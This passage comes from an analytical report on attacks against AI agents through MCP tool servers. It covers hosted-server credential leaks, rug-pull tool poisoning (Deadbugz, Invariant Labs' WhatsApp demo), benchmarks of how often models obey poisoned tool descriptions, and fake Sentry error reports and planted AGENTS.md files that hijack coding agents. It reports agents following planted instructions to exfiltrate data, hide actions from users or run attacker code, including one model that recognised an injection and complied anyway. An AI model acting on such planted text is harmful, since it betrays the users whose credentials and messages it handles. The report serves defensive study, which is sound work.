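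The largest difference is that a hostile tool server can also plant instructions for the model in its descriptions or results, and can change them while it is running. The publisher of postmark-mcp did not do this. Reviewing the code of postmark-mcp would have revealed the blind copy, but a company that connects to a server on someone else's computer usually cannot see that server's code.

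## The Smithery flaw that exposed thousands of hosted tool servers

A company that uses a hosted tool server depends on the host as well as the server's author. Smithery is a service that lists MCP servers and hosts many of them for their authors. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, found a flaw at Smithery that exposed a single credential giving control of more than 3,000 applications, most of them tool servers.

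To host a tool server on Smithery, an author puts its code on GitHub. Smithery builds the code into a package, runs it on machines at the cloud company Fly.io and gives users an address to connect to. Users don't have to install anything, and authors don't have to keep a machine running.

### One credential with too much power

Smithery's software built each server by following instructions from the server's author, including which files to use. GitGuardian found that the software did not check whether those files belonged to the author's project. Its researchers submitted a test server and got back files from the build machine, one of which contained a Fly.io credential.

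The Smithery flaw is a confused deputy problem in almost the form Hardy described. Like the compiler at Tymshare, Smithery's build software used its own permission to open files for an outsider who lacked that permission.

The build machine needed the credential only to reach the storage for Smithery's finished packages. Fly.io uses the same type of credential for package storage and for controlling running machines, with only the permissions differing, and Smithery's credential had permissions for both. The researchers used it to list 3,243 applications, including parts of Smithery's own service, and confirmed that they could run commands on the machines behind them. Leaking a credential limited to package storage would still have been serious, but it would not have let them run commands on those machines.

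GitGuardian discovered the flaw on 10 June and reported it on 13 June with a complete demonstration. Smithery replied the same day, replaced the credential on 14 June and finished the fix on 15 June. In its account, published on 15 October, GitGuardian said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. French (2025), in *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers*, likewise reports no sign of criminal use. Neither account covers how long the flaw had existed before June or whether anyone searched Smithery's logs for earlier intruders, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be after a full investigation.

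GitGuardian says in its summary that the flaw "compromised thousands of AI servers", which is more than the researchers demonstrated. They could control those servers, but in the tests they describe, they ran a harmless command and recorded the traffic that reached one server.

### What an attacker could have reached

Suppose the support agent's warehouse server runs on a hosting service like Smithery, and an attacker has gained the same control that GitGuardian's researchers gained. An employee asks the agent for a customer's order history. The client sends the call to the hosted server, along with a credential for the warehouse. The attacker can read the request, copy the credential, see the returned records and change the result before the model receives it.

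| What the attacker controls | What they could do with it | Why it is hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The server's running code | Change what a tool does | The author's code on GitHub stays the same |
| The server's traffic | Read requests and results | Copying does not alter the answers |
| Credentials that users send | Sign in to the services behind the tools | The services receive a valid credential |
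| Text returned to the model | Plant instructions that steer the agent towards its other tools | The text comes from a server the company has approved |

GitGuardian demonstrated the third risk with its recording, which included a request containing an API key, a fixed code that identifies a program to a service. GitGuardian estimates that an attacker could have collected thousands of customers' keys to hundreds of services this way.

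The user would have connected to the same address as before, and an honest author would have found the published code untouched. Checking for the official source, pinning a version and comparing updates could have stopped the malicious publisher of postmark-mcp, but they would have failed here. They all examine the code an author publishes, and a user of a hosted server cannot confirm that the host is running that code. A client that compared tool descriptions with the approved ones could have detected a changed description, but it would have missed an attacker who only copied data.

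Smithery's repair also did not disable any user keys that someone might already have copied. Replacing the Fly.io credential shut out anyone using it, but a copied key to another service would have kept working until the user replaced it.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived tokens

Most of the MCP servers GitGuardian describes rely on API keys that stay valid indefinitely. The main alternative is OAuth, a standard in which the user signs in to the service directly and the service issues an access token that expires and has limited permissions. MCP has supported OAuth since March 2025, but a tool server can use it only if the service behind the tool supports it too.

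As an example, suppose an attacker copies a credential from a hosted server and loses access to that server a few minutes later.

| Copied credential | What it opens | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| API key with full access | The whole account | Until someone revokes it |
| One-hour token with full access | The whole account | Up to an hour |
| One-hour token that can only read order status | Order status | Up to an hour |

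A short token lifetime helps much less while the attacker is still on the server, because each new token arrives there too. Many services also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that lets a program get new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. If the server stores the refresh token, the attacker can steal it too. Narrow permissions limit the damage in both situations, so they are usually the better choice for a company that can get only one of the two improvements.

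Long-lived keys are also at risk on users' own computers. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, a study by the security company Trail of Bits, found that many MCP set-ups kept long-lived keys as plain text on the user's disk, often in files that any program or person on the computer could read. Some official servers, including those for GitLab and Google Maps, took their keys from settings files of this kind. The study gives examples but no count, so it doesn't show how common the problem is across all servers.

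Keys also leaked through conversations. Some users typed a key into the chat so that the model could pass it to a tool server, and the application then saved the whole conversation to disk. Trail of Bits found conversation logs from two code editors, Cursor and Windsurf, that other users of the computer could read. A community-built server for the design tool Figma also accepted the key through a tool call and saved it in a readable file. On some computers, other users could change that file too, so an attacker could replace the key with one for their own account. The victim would then unknowingly save private designs to the attacker's account.

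A thief needs no sophisticated method to read such files. Malware could collect them, a flaw in an unrelated program might expose them, and a backup service may copy them to the cloud. Trail of Bits advises server developers to use the encrypted credential stores built into Windows and macOS. These stores protect the key on the user's disk, but the key still travels to the host if the tool server runs there.

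The security of tokens also depends on correct software at both ends. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported a flaw in the official kit for writing MCP software in Python. A malicious server could redirect the sign-in exchange and steal the credentials. The maintainers have fixed it. A month later, they disclosed five flaws in the equivalent kit for TypeScript. One of them let a server accept tokens issued for a different service, which defeats much of the purpose of a narrow token. According to Cornelißen's *MCP-SDK* (2026), installing the update does not fix this flaw unless developers also change a setting.

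### The theft through Salesloft Drift

Two months after Smithery repaired its flaw, a thief exploited a similar store of credentials at Salesloft, a sales software company. Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, held access tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce and other services. None of the reports on the incident describes Drift as an MCP server, but like a hosted tool server, it stored many companies' credentials in one place.

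Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the investigation by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, which they used from 8 to 18 August to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that nobody knew how the intruder had entered the GitHub account, and Salesloft's summary of the finished investigation doesn't explain it either.

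The stolen data included support cases, customer accounts, user details and sales opportunities. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in Google's advisory on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the thief mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the data, the thief searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data warehouse service. People paste credentials into support cases when they ask for help, so a company that removes them from its tickets would have limited how far this thief could go.

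The often-repeated figure of 700 victims is unconfirmed. Google's threat analysts told The Hacker News (2025) in August that they knew of more than 700 *potentially* affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. Google's advisory and Salesloft's notices give no total. The thief could probably reach hundreds of companies, but nobody has published a confirmed count of those that lost data.

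Salesloft initially said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the thief had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. A company whose supplier has had one kind of token stolen should probably replace all the credentials that supplier holds, without waiting for proof that the others were taken.

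Drift's tokens were OAuth tokens, so OAuth did not prevent the theft, but it did make the response faster. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, including the refresh tokens. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the relevant service.

Judging by Salesloft's instructions to investigators, customers could probably have blocked the thief by setting Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from Drift's internet addresses. Drift's legitimate traffic came from a known set of addresses, but the thief connected from elsewhere, often through the anonymity network Tor. Address limits offer less protection in a case like Smithery's, where the attacker controls the host's own machines and can send requests from the expected address.

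Other companies were less exposed because they had given Drift less access. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce. Its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down its Drift account and all its connections in April, before the thief began exporting data.

### A tool server breached in November 2026

An attacker exploited a flaw in a tool server run by Mittwald, a German web-hosting company. By contrast, nobody is known to have exploited the Smithery flaw, and the Salesloft tokens did not pass through a tool server. Mittwald's MCP server let customers connect AI assistants to mStudio, its platform for managing websites. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, reports that the attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October 2026 and exploited it on 27 October. Mittwald noticed unusual activity on 4 November and switched the server off. By then the attacker had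 compromised 56 customer projects.

The attacker stole session tokens, which keep users signed in, but no passwords. Each token gave access to every project its user could reach. Many of Mittwald's customers are web agencies, so one token might give access to several clients' websites. Mittwald revoked all the tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. It also told customers who had used the MCP server since 27 October to replace any credentials stored in their projects and to check for accounts they had not created, because an intruder could have used a stolen token to create another means of access.

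Mittwald has not explained what the flaw was. Martin (2026) points out in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that it is also unclear whether the error was in the company's own code or in the open-source MCP software it used. If it was in the open-source software, other companies might have had the same flaw. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI because some steps followed each other within seconds, but an ordinary script can work that fast too. As of 13 November, the MCP server was still offline.

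### Is it safer to avoid hosting services?

A hosting service keeps many companies' credentials behind one set of defences, which makes it an attractive target. In its 2025 investigations, Mandiant repeatedly saw attackers break into software suppliers, steal keys and tokens, and use them to enter the systems of the suppliers' customers (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

But running tool servers separately has its own drawbacks. Smithery fixed its flaw for everyone in two days, whereas each user of postmark-mcp had to find and remove their own copy. Many small operators also run their servers badly. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX studied 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers and found expired domains and servers put online through consumer tunnelling services. An author who can't maintain a server properly may be better off using a competent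 host.

The choice should therefore depend on what the tool server can reach. A server that looks up weather forecasts can run almost anywhere, because a stolen key would do little harm. If a server holds a credential to the customer database, the company has good reason to run that server itself, provided it has staff to maintain it. If the company uses a host anyway, it should at least limit the credential to reading the records the server needs for its task.

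### Who can apply which control

Several parties share responsibility for a hosted tool server, and some of the most effective controls are out of the user's hands.

| Who acts | Control | Effect in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Keep authors' build instructions away from the host's own files | Closes the flaw GitGuardian found |
| Host | Give each internal credential only the permissions its job needs | Smithery's leaked credential could not have controlled running servers |
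| Host | Prepare to revoke all users' tokens at once | Ends the use of stolen tokens, as at Salesloft and Mittwald |
| Server's author | Use OAuth with narrow, short-lived tokens where the service offers them | Leaves a thief with less access for less time |
| Server's author | Never ask users to type keys into the chat | Keeps keys out of conversation logs |
| User's organisation | Connect only the services it needs and remove unused connections | Gives the supplier fewer tokens to lose, as with Sophos and Secureworks |
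| User's organisation | Accept a supplier's token only from the supplier's addresses | Would probably have blocked the exports from Salesforce |
| User's organisation | Watch for bulk exports through a supplier's account | Could have revealed the Drift theft while it was under way |

Developers who hosted servers on Smithery had no control over the build flaw or the Fly.io credential. They do choose which credentials their servers request, and therefore how much a breach at the host would expose. But if a service doesn't support OAuth, even a careful developer has to ask users for an API key, which is why Trail of Bits wants every web service with a public interface to add OAuth.

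Hosts and their customers also need to keep logs for a long time, and Kutscher recommends well beyond the usual 90 days. In the Salesloft case, Mandiant dated the first suspicious activity to 22 March, but Salesloft did not revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens until 20 August, about five months later. By then, a company that kept logs for 90 days would have lost the record of the first two months.

The user's organisation can prepare for a breach at its host by keeping a list of every credential the host holds, what each one gives access to and who can revoke it. Drift's customers could look up their connections in the product's settings until Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September.

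## Deadbugz, the tool server that changed its instructions after approval

In August 2026, Pillar Security reported on Deadbugz, a tool server that planted instructions for the model, something the publisher of postmark-mcp never did. The server offered two tools, for formatting and summarising text, and both worked normally at first. After a client had made three calls, the server began sending new tool descriptions with instructions for the agent to look for credentials on the user's computer and hide the search from the user.

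Pillar calls the campaign Deadbugz. The server's promoter tried to spread it through pull requests on GitHub, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Fogel (2026) reports in *Deadbugz* that one account sent 23 of them to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects within about 75 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen added the remote server's address to a project's MCP settings, four pointed the client to a hidden script on the user's computer, and two proposed the server for directories or listings. If maintainers had accepted one of the 17, the client of anyone using that project's settings could have connected to the server.

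When Fogel checked, maintainers had closed 19 of the 23 pull requests without merging them through GitHub's normal process, and the other four were still open. Fogel reports no victims or stolen credentials, and no theft had been publicly confirmed as of early December 2026. Pillar's researchers did confirm that the server was running and that its instructions changed after three harmless requests. Deadbugz is therefore good evidence that someone tried this method outside a laboratory, but not that it succeeded. Fogel attributes the campaign to the GitHub account and doesn't name a person behind it.

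### What each kind of review would have found

Fogel describes the three-call delay as a way to evade researchers, because a short test ends before the descriptions change. But the same account had published the server's source code, which contained both the trigger and the later instructions, so anyone who read it carefully would have found them.

| Review | What the reviewer would have seen | Would it have revealed the attack? |
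|---|---|---|
| Reading the pull request | In most cases, a few lines of settings with a server's address | Only if the reviewer investigated the server behind the address |
| Reading the first tool descriptions | Two ordinary text tools | No |
| Trying the tools once or twice | Correct results | No |
| Reading the server's published code | The trigger and the malicious text | Yes |
| Comparing later descriptions with the approved ones | Different text after the third call | Yes, at the moment of the change |

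A code review is less reliable for other remote servers because users cannot confirm which code is running. Comparing descriptions avoids this problem because the client examines what the server sends.

### The demonstrations of April 2025

The method was 16 months old when Deadbugz appeared. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning". The company, which developed security software for agents, also warned of a "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool description after the user has approved it.

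Six days later, Invariant Labs demonstrated such a change in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The researchers connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp tool server and to their own server, which offered a fact of the day. Their server sent a harmless description when the user first approved it and a different one the second time it started. The new description contained instructions for using WhatsApp's message tool. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent sent it to a number the researchers had chosen and included the user's chat history, without having to call the fact-of-the-day tool.

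One server can influence another's tool in this way because the model reads the descriptions from all connected servers together. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing".

Suppose the support agent from the earlier examples also uses a text-formatting server, and that server's operator adds a false rule about email to a tool description. When an employee asks the agent to answer a customer, the model follows the rule and calls the genuine email tool with the wrong recipient. The email server receives a well-formed call with a valid token and sends the message. The logs show no call to the formatting server, so an investigator would have to know which descriptions the model had in its context at the time.

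In the postmark-mcp case, the server added the hidden recipient after the employee had approved the call. With Deadbugz, the wrong address is already in the call when the client asks for approval, so an attentive employee could notice it. A rule that limits recipients could also block the call before it reaches the email server.

Invariant Labs found that its own attack was easy to overlook. The approval window showed the recipient only as a phone number, which a user who relies on a contact list might not recognise. The stolen messages were outside the visible part of the text field, a weakness that Huang and colleagues later found in other clients. Confining the malicious server to a sandbox would not have helped, because its code did nothing harmful.

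The first post describes a similar test in Cursor with a genuine email server and a malicious server that offered a tool for adding numbers. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs did not report in either post how many attempts failed, so the demonstrations show that the method can work but not how often.

### Comparing each new description with the approved one

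Fogel and Invariant Labs recommend that clients store a fingerprint of each approved description. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a text. Changing even one character of the text produces a different code, even if that character is invisible on screen and a person would miss it.

The client computes the fingerprint again whenever the server sends its list of tools. If the fingerprints match, the agent continues as before. If they differ, the client should keep the new description out of the model's context, show the user both versions and ask for a new approval. With Deadbugz, the fingerprints would have differed the first time the client requested the list after the third call. The instructions about credentials would not have reached the model unless someone approved them, so the outcome would not have depended on whether the model would follow them.

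The comparison has to include everything the server supplies as instructions or guidance. Deadbugz also changed its prompt templates, which are ready-made messages a server offers to clients, so checking only the tool descriptions would have missed part of the attack. The client must keep the fingerprints between sessions, because Invariant Labs' server changed its description at a restart.

Shen and colleagues describe servers that change in small steps, none alarming on its own. A reviewer who sees only what changed since the previous version might approve every step. It would help to also show the reviewer what has changed since the version the company originally examined.

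According to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), MCP does not force a new approval when a tool's definition changes. A server can announce that its tool list has changed, but the announcement only prompts the client to request the list again. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) reports a case in which the official MCP software kit for Python failed to send the announcement, so the client did not learn that a description had changed. A hostile operator could also leave the announcement out, so the client has to compare the approved and current descriptions itself.

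In March 2026 Shen and colleagues wrote that MCP clients did not alert users when tool definitions changed. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) later examined the code of 11 frameworks for building agents and found that none compared a new tool description with an earlier one. The frameworks requested the tool list at most once per session, so an agent built on one of them would have kept Deadbugz's original descriptions until the session ended. This protection is an accident of their design, and it ends once the agent reconnects to a server that has changed.

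#### Who should make the comparison?

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about tool poisoning and related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that the host's review of tool calls protects users, "not a notification the attacker controls". They are right that a notification from a hostile server is worthless as a safeguard. But the review happens after the model has read the changed text, and the WhatsApp demonstration shows how harmless a bad call can look.

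Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the tool server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted. The company behind Haystack, another framework, likewise expects users to vet a tool server as they would any outside service. Leaving the vetting to users is reasonable if a server stays the same afterwards. Deadbugz was built to pass the first check and then change, so vetting has to continue for as long as the server is connected.

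Comparison also flags changes by honest operators, who might correct a mistake or explain a new option. The client would ask for approval each time, which adds to approval fatigue. In a company, it would be better for an administrator to review each change once for everyone than for each employee to decide in the middle of a task.

Even tools that seem harmless, such as text formatters, need the review, because Invariant Labs used a fact-of-the-day tool to misdirect private messages.

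Comparing fingerprints also fails to catch a description that was already malicious when the user approved it, because the client would have stored the fingerprint of the malicious text. It would not have exposed the change to postmark-mcp's code. It can also miss instructions in a tool's results, because results normally differ between calls. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend the comparison but did not test it, so its effect in everyday use is still unmeasured.

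### How often models obeyed in 2025

If a poisoned description reaches the model, the next step of the attack depends on whether the model follows it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of this in *MCPTox*, using 45 live MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. They report 1,348 test cases, written with the help of language models, but their counts for the three attack types add up to 1,497. In each case, they added a poisoned tool to a server's genuine ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tool call it chose.

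They tested 16 models. Four of these ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, making 20 set-ups. An attack counted as successful if the model chose a genuine tool to carry out the planted instruction. On average, 36.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. The highest rate was 72.8 per cent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective type of attack, which succeeded in 46.7 per cent of cases, kept the action the user had requested but changed one detail, such as the recipient of a message.

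The models rarely recognised an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the planted text. In 18.9 per cent of failures, however, it had tried to call the poisoned tool. The researchers did not count these cases as successes because they were looking for attacks that used only genuine tools, so the average success rate understates how often the planted text influenced the model.

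Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is strongest for reasoning, which raised the attack's success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in the four Qwen3 models they tested with and without it. The evidence for size is weaker, because the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one in both modes, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

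A second test, *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), covered 10 models and 2,000 attack instances. The agents ran real tools, and the researchers checked whether each attack had achieved its aim, such as altering a sensitive file. Across twelve types of attack, the average success rate was 40.35 per cent. For instructions planted in tool descriptions, it was 20.21 per cent, ranging from 0 for Llama 3.3 70B to 66.89 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet.

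The same model could get very different results in the two tests. GPT-4o-mini followed 61.8 per cent of the attacks in *MCPTox* but only 2.62 per cent of the planted descriptions in MCP Security Bench. In the second test, however, it also followed 91.8 per cent of the instructions that a tool's result presented as coming from the user. GPT-5 had the opposite weakness, following 48.85 per cent of the planted descriptions but almost none of the false user messages. A company that chose a model using only one of these figures could easily misjudge how vulnerable it was to other attacks.

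Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the models finished the user's own task during an attack. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest overall attack rate, 19.74 per cent, but completed only 34.1 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5 completed 84.33 per cent and had an attack rate of 37.17 per cent. An attack on a weak model may fail because the model cannot carry out the tool calls that the attack requires.

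Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, found a much higher rate. They tested ten combinations of five models and three clients, and ran each attack 15 times per combination. Poisoned tool entries succeeded in 89.3 per cent of the runs on average. With GPT-4o, they succeeded every time in one client and never in another, mostly because the clients had different standing instructions. The researchers built only one test server for each type of attack, so 89.3 per cent is the success rate of a single poisoned tool, and the rate for another might be much higher or lower.

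### Newer models

All three tests used models from 2025 or earlier, which are now out of date. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran a larger test with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. They used the 11 frameworks and also connected to the models directly. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but the only Google model was Gemma 3 27B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. Overall, 22.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

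| Study | What counted as success | What the researchers compared | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The model chose the harmful call | 20 model set-ups | 36.5% | 5.1% to 72.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, tool descriptions only | The attack achieved its aim in a test workspace | 10 models | 20.2% | 0% to 66.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, poisoned tool entries only | The attack had its intended effect | 10 combinations of client and model | 89.3% | 0% to 100% |
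| Shaikh and Montaruli | The agent made a harmful call or contacted the attacker's test address | 18 models | 22.9% | 0.4% to 49.7% |

The averages don't show a trend over time, because each study used different attacks and defined success differently. Comparing models within the 2026 test is more useful. Claude Fable 5 obeyed in 2 of 465 valid results, or 0.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed in 1.9 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.5 obeyed in 12.4 per cent and Amazon Nova Pro in 49.7 per cent.

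The newest Anthropic models in the test were more capable and much more resistant than their predecessors, contrary to the pattern in the 2025 studies. But newer models from other companies were not always safer. Mistral Large 3 obeyed in 43.7 per cent of cases, about twice as often as Mistral Large 2.

The choice of framework mattered less on average. The rates for nine of the twelve configurations fell between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. The difference could be larger for individual models. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine configurations. These results count against Huang and colleagues' claim that the client matters more than the model, although Shaikh and Montaruli tested frameworks rather than finished products such as Cursor.

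In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the description as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A warning in the agent's reply therefore does not prove that the attack failed, and an investigator should check which calls the agent made.

Better resistance to persuasive text also doesn't prevent every attack. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older and newer models on tools supplied by web pages. Attacks that relied mainly on the wording of a tool description succeeded up to 18 percentage points less often against the newer models, but attacks that exploited gaps in the protocol still succeeded in at least 94 per cent of cases on average.

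### What the rates mean for a real company

Shaikh and Montaruli recorded 2,113 successful attacks among 9,215 valid results, a rate of 22.9 per cent. The planted secret reached their test address in only 255 of these attacks, or 2.8 per cent of the valid results, so the success rate is not a rate of data theft. But 2.8 per cent is too low an estimate of theft, because in 1,067 other cases the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but was not built to pass anything on. A real attacker's server would have received whatever the agent put in that call.

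The result also depends on which tools the agent has. The agents in this test could read files and send web requests. The support agent cannot read files on the employee's computer, so it could not have followed Deadbugz's instructions to search there, whatever its model's success rate. But it can query customer records and send email, and a malicious description written for those tools could still cause harm. A company should therefore consider which harmful actions its tools allow before it looks at a published success rate.

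None of the four studies measured how people respond to approval prompts, though the share of harmful calls that people reject could matter as much as how often the model makes them. If a model makes the harmful call in 20 of 100 attempts and employees reject half of those calls, 10 attempts would succeed. If employees approve everything out of habit, all 20 would. Employees might never see the first harmful step if the client approves read-only calls automatically.

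A low rate per attempt can also mislead because a poisoned description stays in the context for every request. If a model obeyed it at random in 1 per cent of requests, the chance that it would do so at least once in 100 requests would be about 63 per cent. In practice, whether an attack works seems to depend heavily on the particular combination of model, framework and attack. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their full test twice, and 93.5 per cent of the results were the same. If each result had been an independent draw at the average rate, about 65 per cent would have matched. An attack that fails once against a given set-up is therefore more likely to fail again than the average suggests, and one that works once will probably keep working.

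The tests used fixed attacks based on published techniques. Shaikh and Montaruli note that some models may have done well because their training data included similar examples. An attacker who adapts the text to a particular company's agent could succeed more often, so even 0.4 per cent is not a safe upper limit on a model's failure rate.

Choosing a resistant model is still worthwhile, given the gap between 0.4 and 49.7 per cent. But the provider can update the model, and eight of the 18 model names in the test did not refer to a fixed version. A company that relies on a model's resistance should test its own agent with harmless planted instructions and a fake secret, using the same tools and approval settings it uses every day. It should repeat the test whenever the model changes. Shaikh and Montaruli have published their test software, which could serve as a starting point.

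## Attacks through error reports and planted instruction files

An attacker can plant instructions in what an agent reads without running a tool server. The instructions can come through a legitimate server or sit in a file on the user's own computer. In 2026, two security companies described such attacks on coding agents, which write and run software. Neither attack changed the code of any legitimate tool server, so a company that reviewed that code, pinned its version and compared its tool descriptions would have found nothing wrong.

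### False error reports at Sentry

Sentry is a service that collects software errors so developers can fix them. When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, code on the page sends Sentry a report and a key that identifies the website's project. Anyone who opens the page can find this key. Sentry documents it as safe to publish because it lets people submit reports but not read them.

That was a reasonable design while only people read the reports, since a false one would mostly waste a developer's time. But Sentry also has an MCP server that lets coding agents retrieve the reports and work on them. For Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), researchers submitted a false error containing instructions that looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing a problem. When a developer asked an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent retrieved the report through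 the MCP server, mistook the planted text for diagnostic information and ran the researchers' code. The code had the developer's privileges, so a real attacker could have stolen cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials.

Sentry's tool server worked as intended when it returned a report that Sentry had stored. The agent was a confused deputy, because the outsider could only submit errors but the agent could run programs. The attacker in AppOmni's ServiceNow demonstration needed a login to file a ticket, but the attacker here needs only the public key. TechSpective (2026) notes that Cloudflare and Datadog also accept error reports through public keys.

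#### What Tenet's figures measure

Tenet found 2,388 "exposed" organisations with valid keys that outsiders could use to submit false reports to Sentry (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*). Sentry is designed to accept reports from outsiders who have these keys, and the figure doesn't show how many of the organisations had connected an agent to Sentry.

The better evidence is that more than 100 agents acted on the false errors. Tenet describes this as controlled testing, but Muncaster writes of "real-world targets", and SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Tenet's summary also refers to confirmed cases at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. The testing could have been both controlled and real-world if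 the agents were real and the code was harmless. Tenet's summary does not mention whether the organisations had agreed to take part.

Muncaster also reports a success rate of 85 per cent across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. He doesn't give the number of attempts, the agent versions, or how often a person had to approve a command, so readers can't use the rate to compare the three products. Dividing 100 by 2,388 doesn't give a success rate, because Tenet may not have tested every exposed organisation.

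Tenet sells agent security, so it has a commercial interest in these results. It launched publicly on 17 June, eight days after publishing them (Riley, 2026, *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*). In August it reported that half of Fortune 500 companies were vulnerable to a related technique that also uses fake reports (Coker, 2026, *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*). That figure, too, is a count of companies that could be attacked and does not show how many were.

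#### The response

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June, six days before publication. Sentry acknowledged it and added a filter for one specific piece of text, according to VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*. Such a filter blocks Tenet's own example but doesn't address the underlying problem. A general filter would be hard to write because genuine error reports can contain almost anything, including code snippets and text that visitors typed.

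As of late June, neither Sentry nor the makers of the main coding agents had released a general fix, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Each side could hold the other responsible, since Sentry delivers what it receives and the agent's maker can't know which tool results came from strangers. The company that connects the two therefore has to decide what an agent may do with an error report. Tenet released its own tool to reduce the risk.

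### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Developers often keep instructions for coding agents, such as how to run the project's tests, in a text file in the project's folder. Codex and several other agents look for a file named AGENTS.md, and Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. The agent reads the file when it starts and follows the instructions in it much as it would follow the user's.

In October 2026, Forever Security reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that it had found a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file was aimed at Codex and disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines. An agent working in that folder had followed it and was about to install a package known to be malicious when Forever's software stopped the agent. The file also included instructions for registering a tool server of the attacker's choice in Codex's settings.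 The security engineer Marc David (2026) explains in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the command that started this server installed the same package.

Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever showed that a website can save a file whose name and contents it controls to the Downloads folder without a click, but did not establish that this happened to the customer. David reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default and displayed a notification, while Brave asked the user first.

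NVIDIA described an earlier attack on Codex that also used a planted AGENTS.md, but the attacker first had to compromise a software package the project relied on. An attacker who can do that can already run some code. An attacker who delivers the file through a website does not need that prior access.

The attack works only if someone starts a coding agent in the affected folder, so Forever goes too far when it tells security leaders that nobody has to "make a mistake" and that everyone who uses both a coding agent and a browser is exposed. Codex also follows an instruction file only in a folder it trusts, although the Downloads folder qualifies once the user has worked there (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in that folder. If each customer is a company, one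 employee doing so could be enough for the company to be counted, so the share of users at risk may be much lower.

#### The reported rates

Forever's researchers ran the customer's file in an isolated virtual machine. In most runs they replaced the malicious package with a harmless program that opened a calculator, and they ran the real package once. They wrote a different file for Claude Code and never found that file on a customer's computer.

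| Agent | File | What the agent did | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The one from the customer's computer | Ran the program named in the file | Over 90% |
| Claude Code | One the researchers wrote | Saved a change to its settings | About 50% |
| Claude Code | One the researchers wrote | Ran code in the same session | About 20% |

The two main figures measure different things, because the file for Claude Code was meant to redirect the agent's requests rather than register a tool server. It contained instructions to send them to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's, on the pretext that this was a company gateway. Each request carried the user's login token, and the researchers were able to use a captured token to act as that user.

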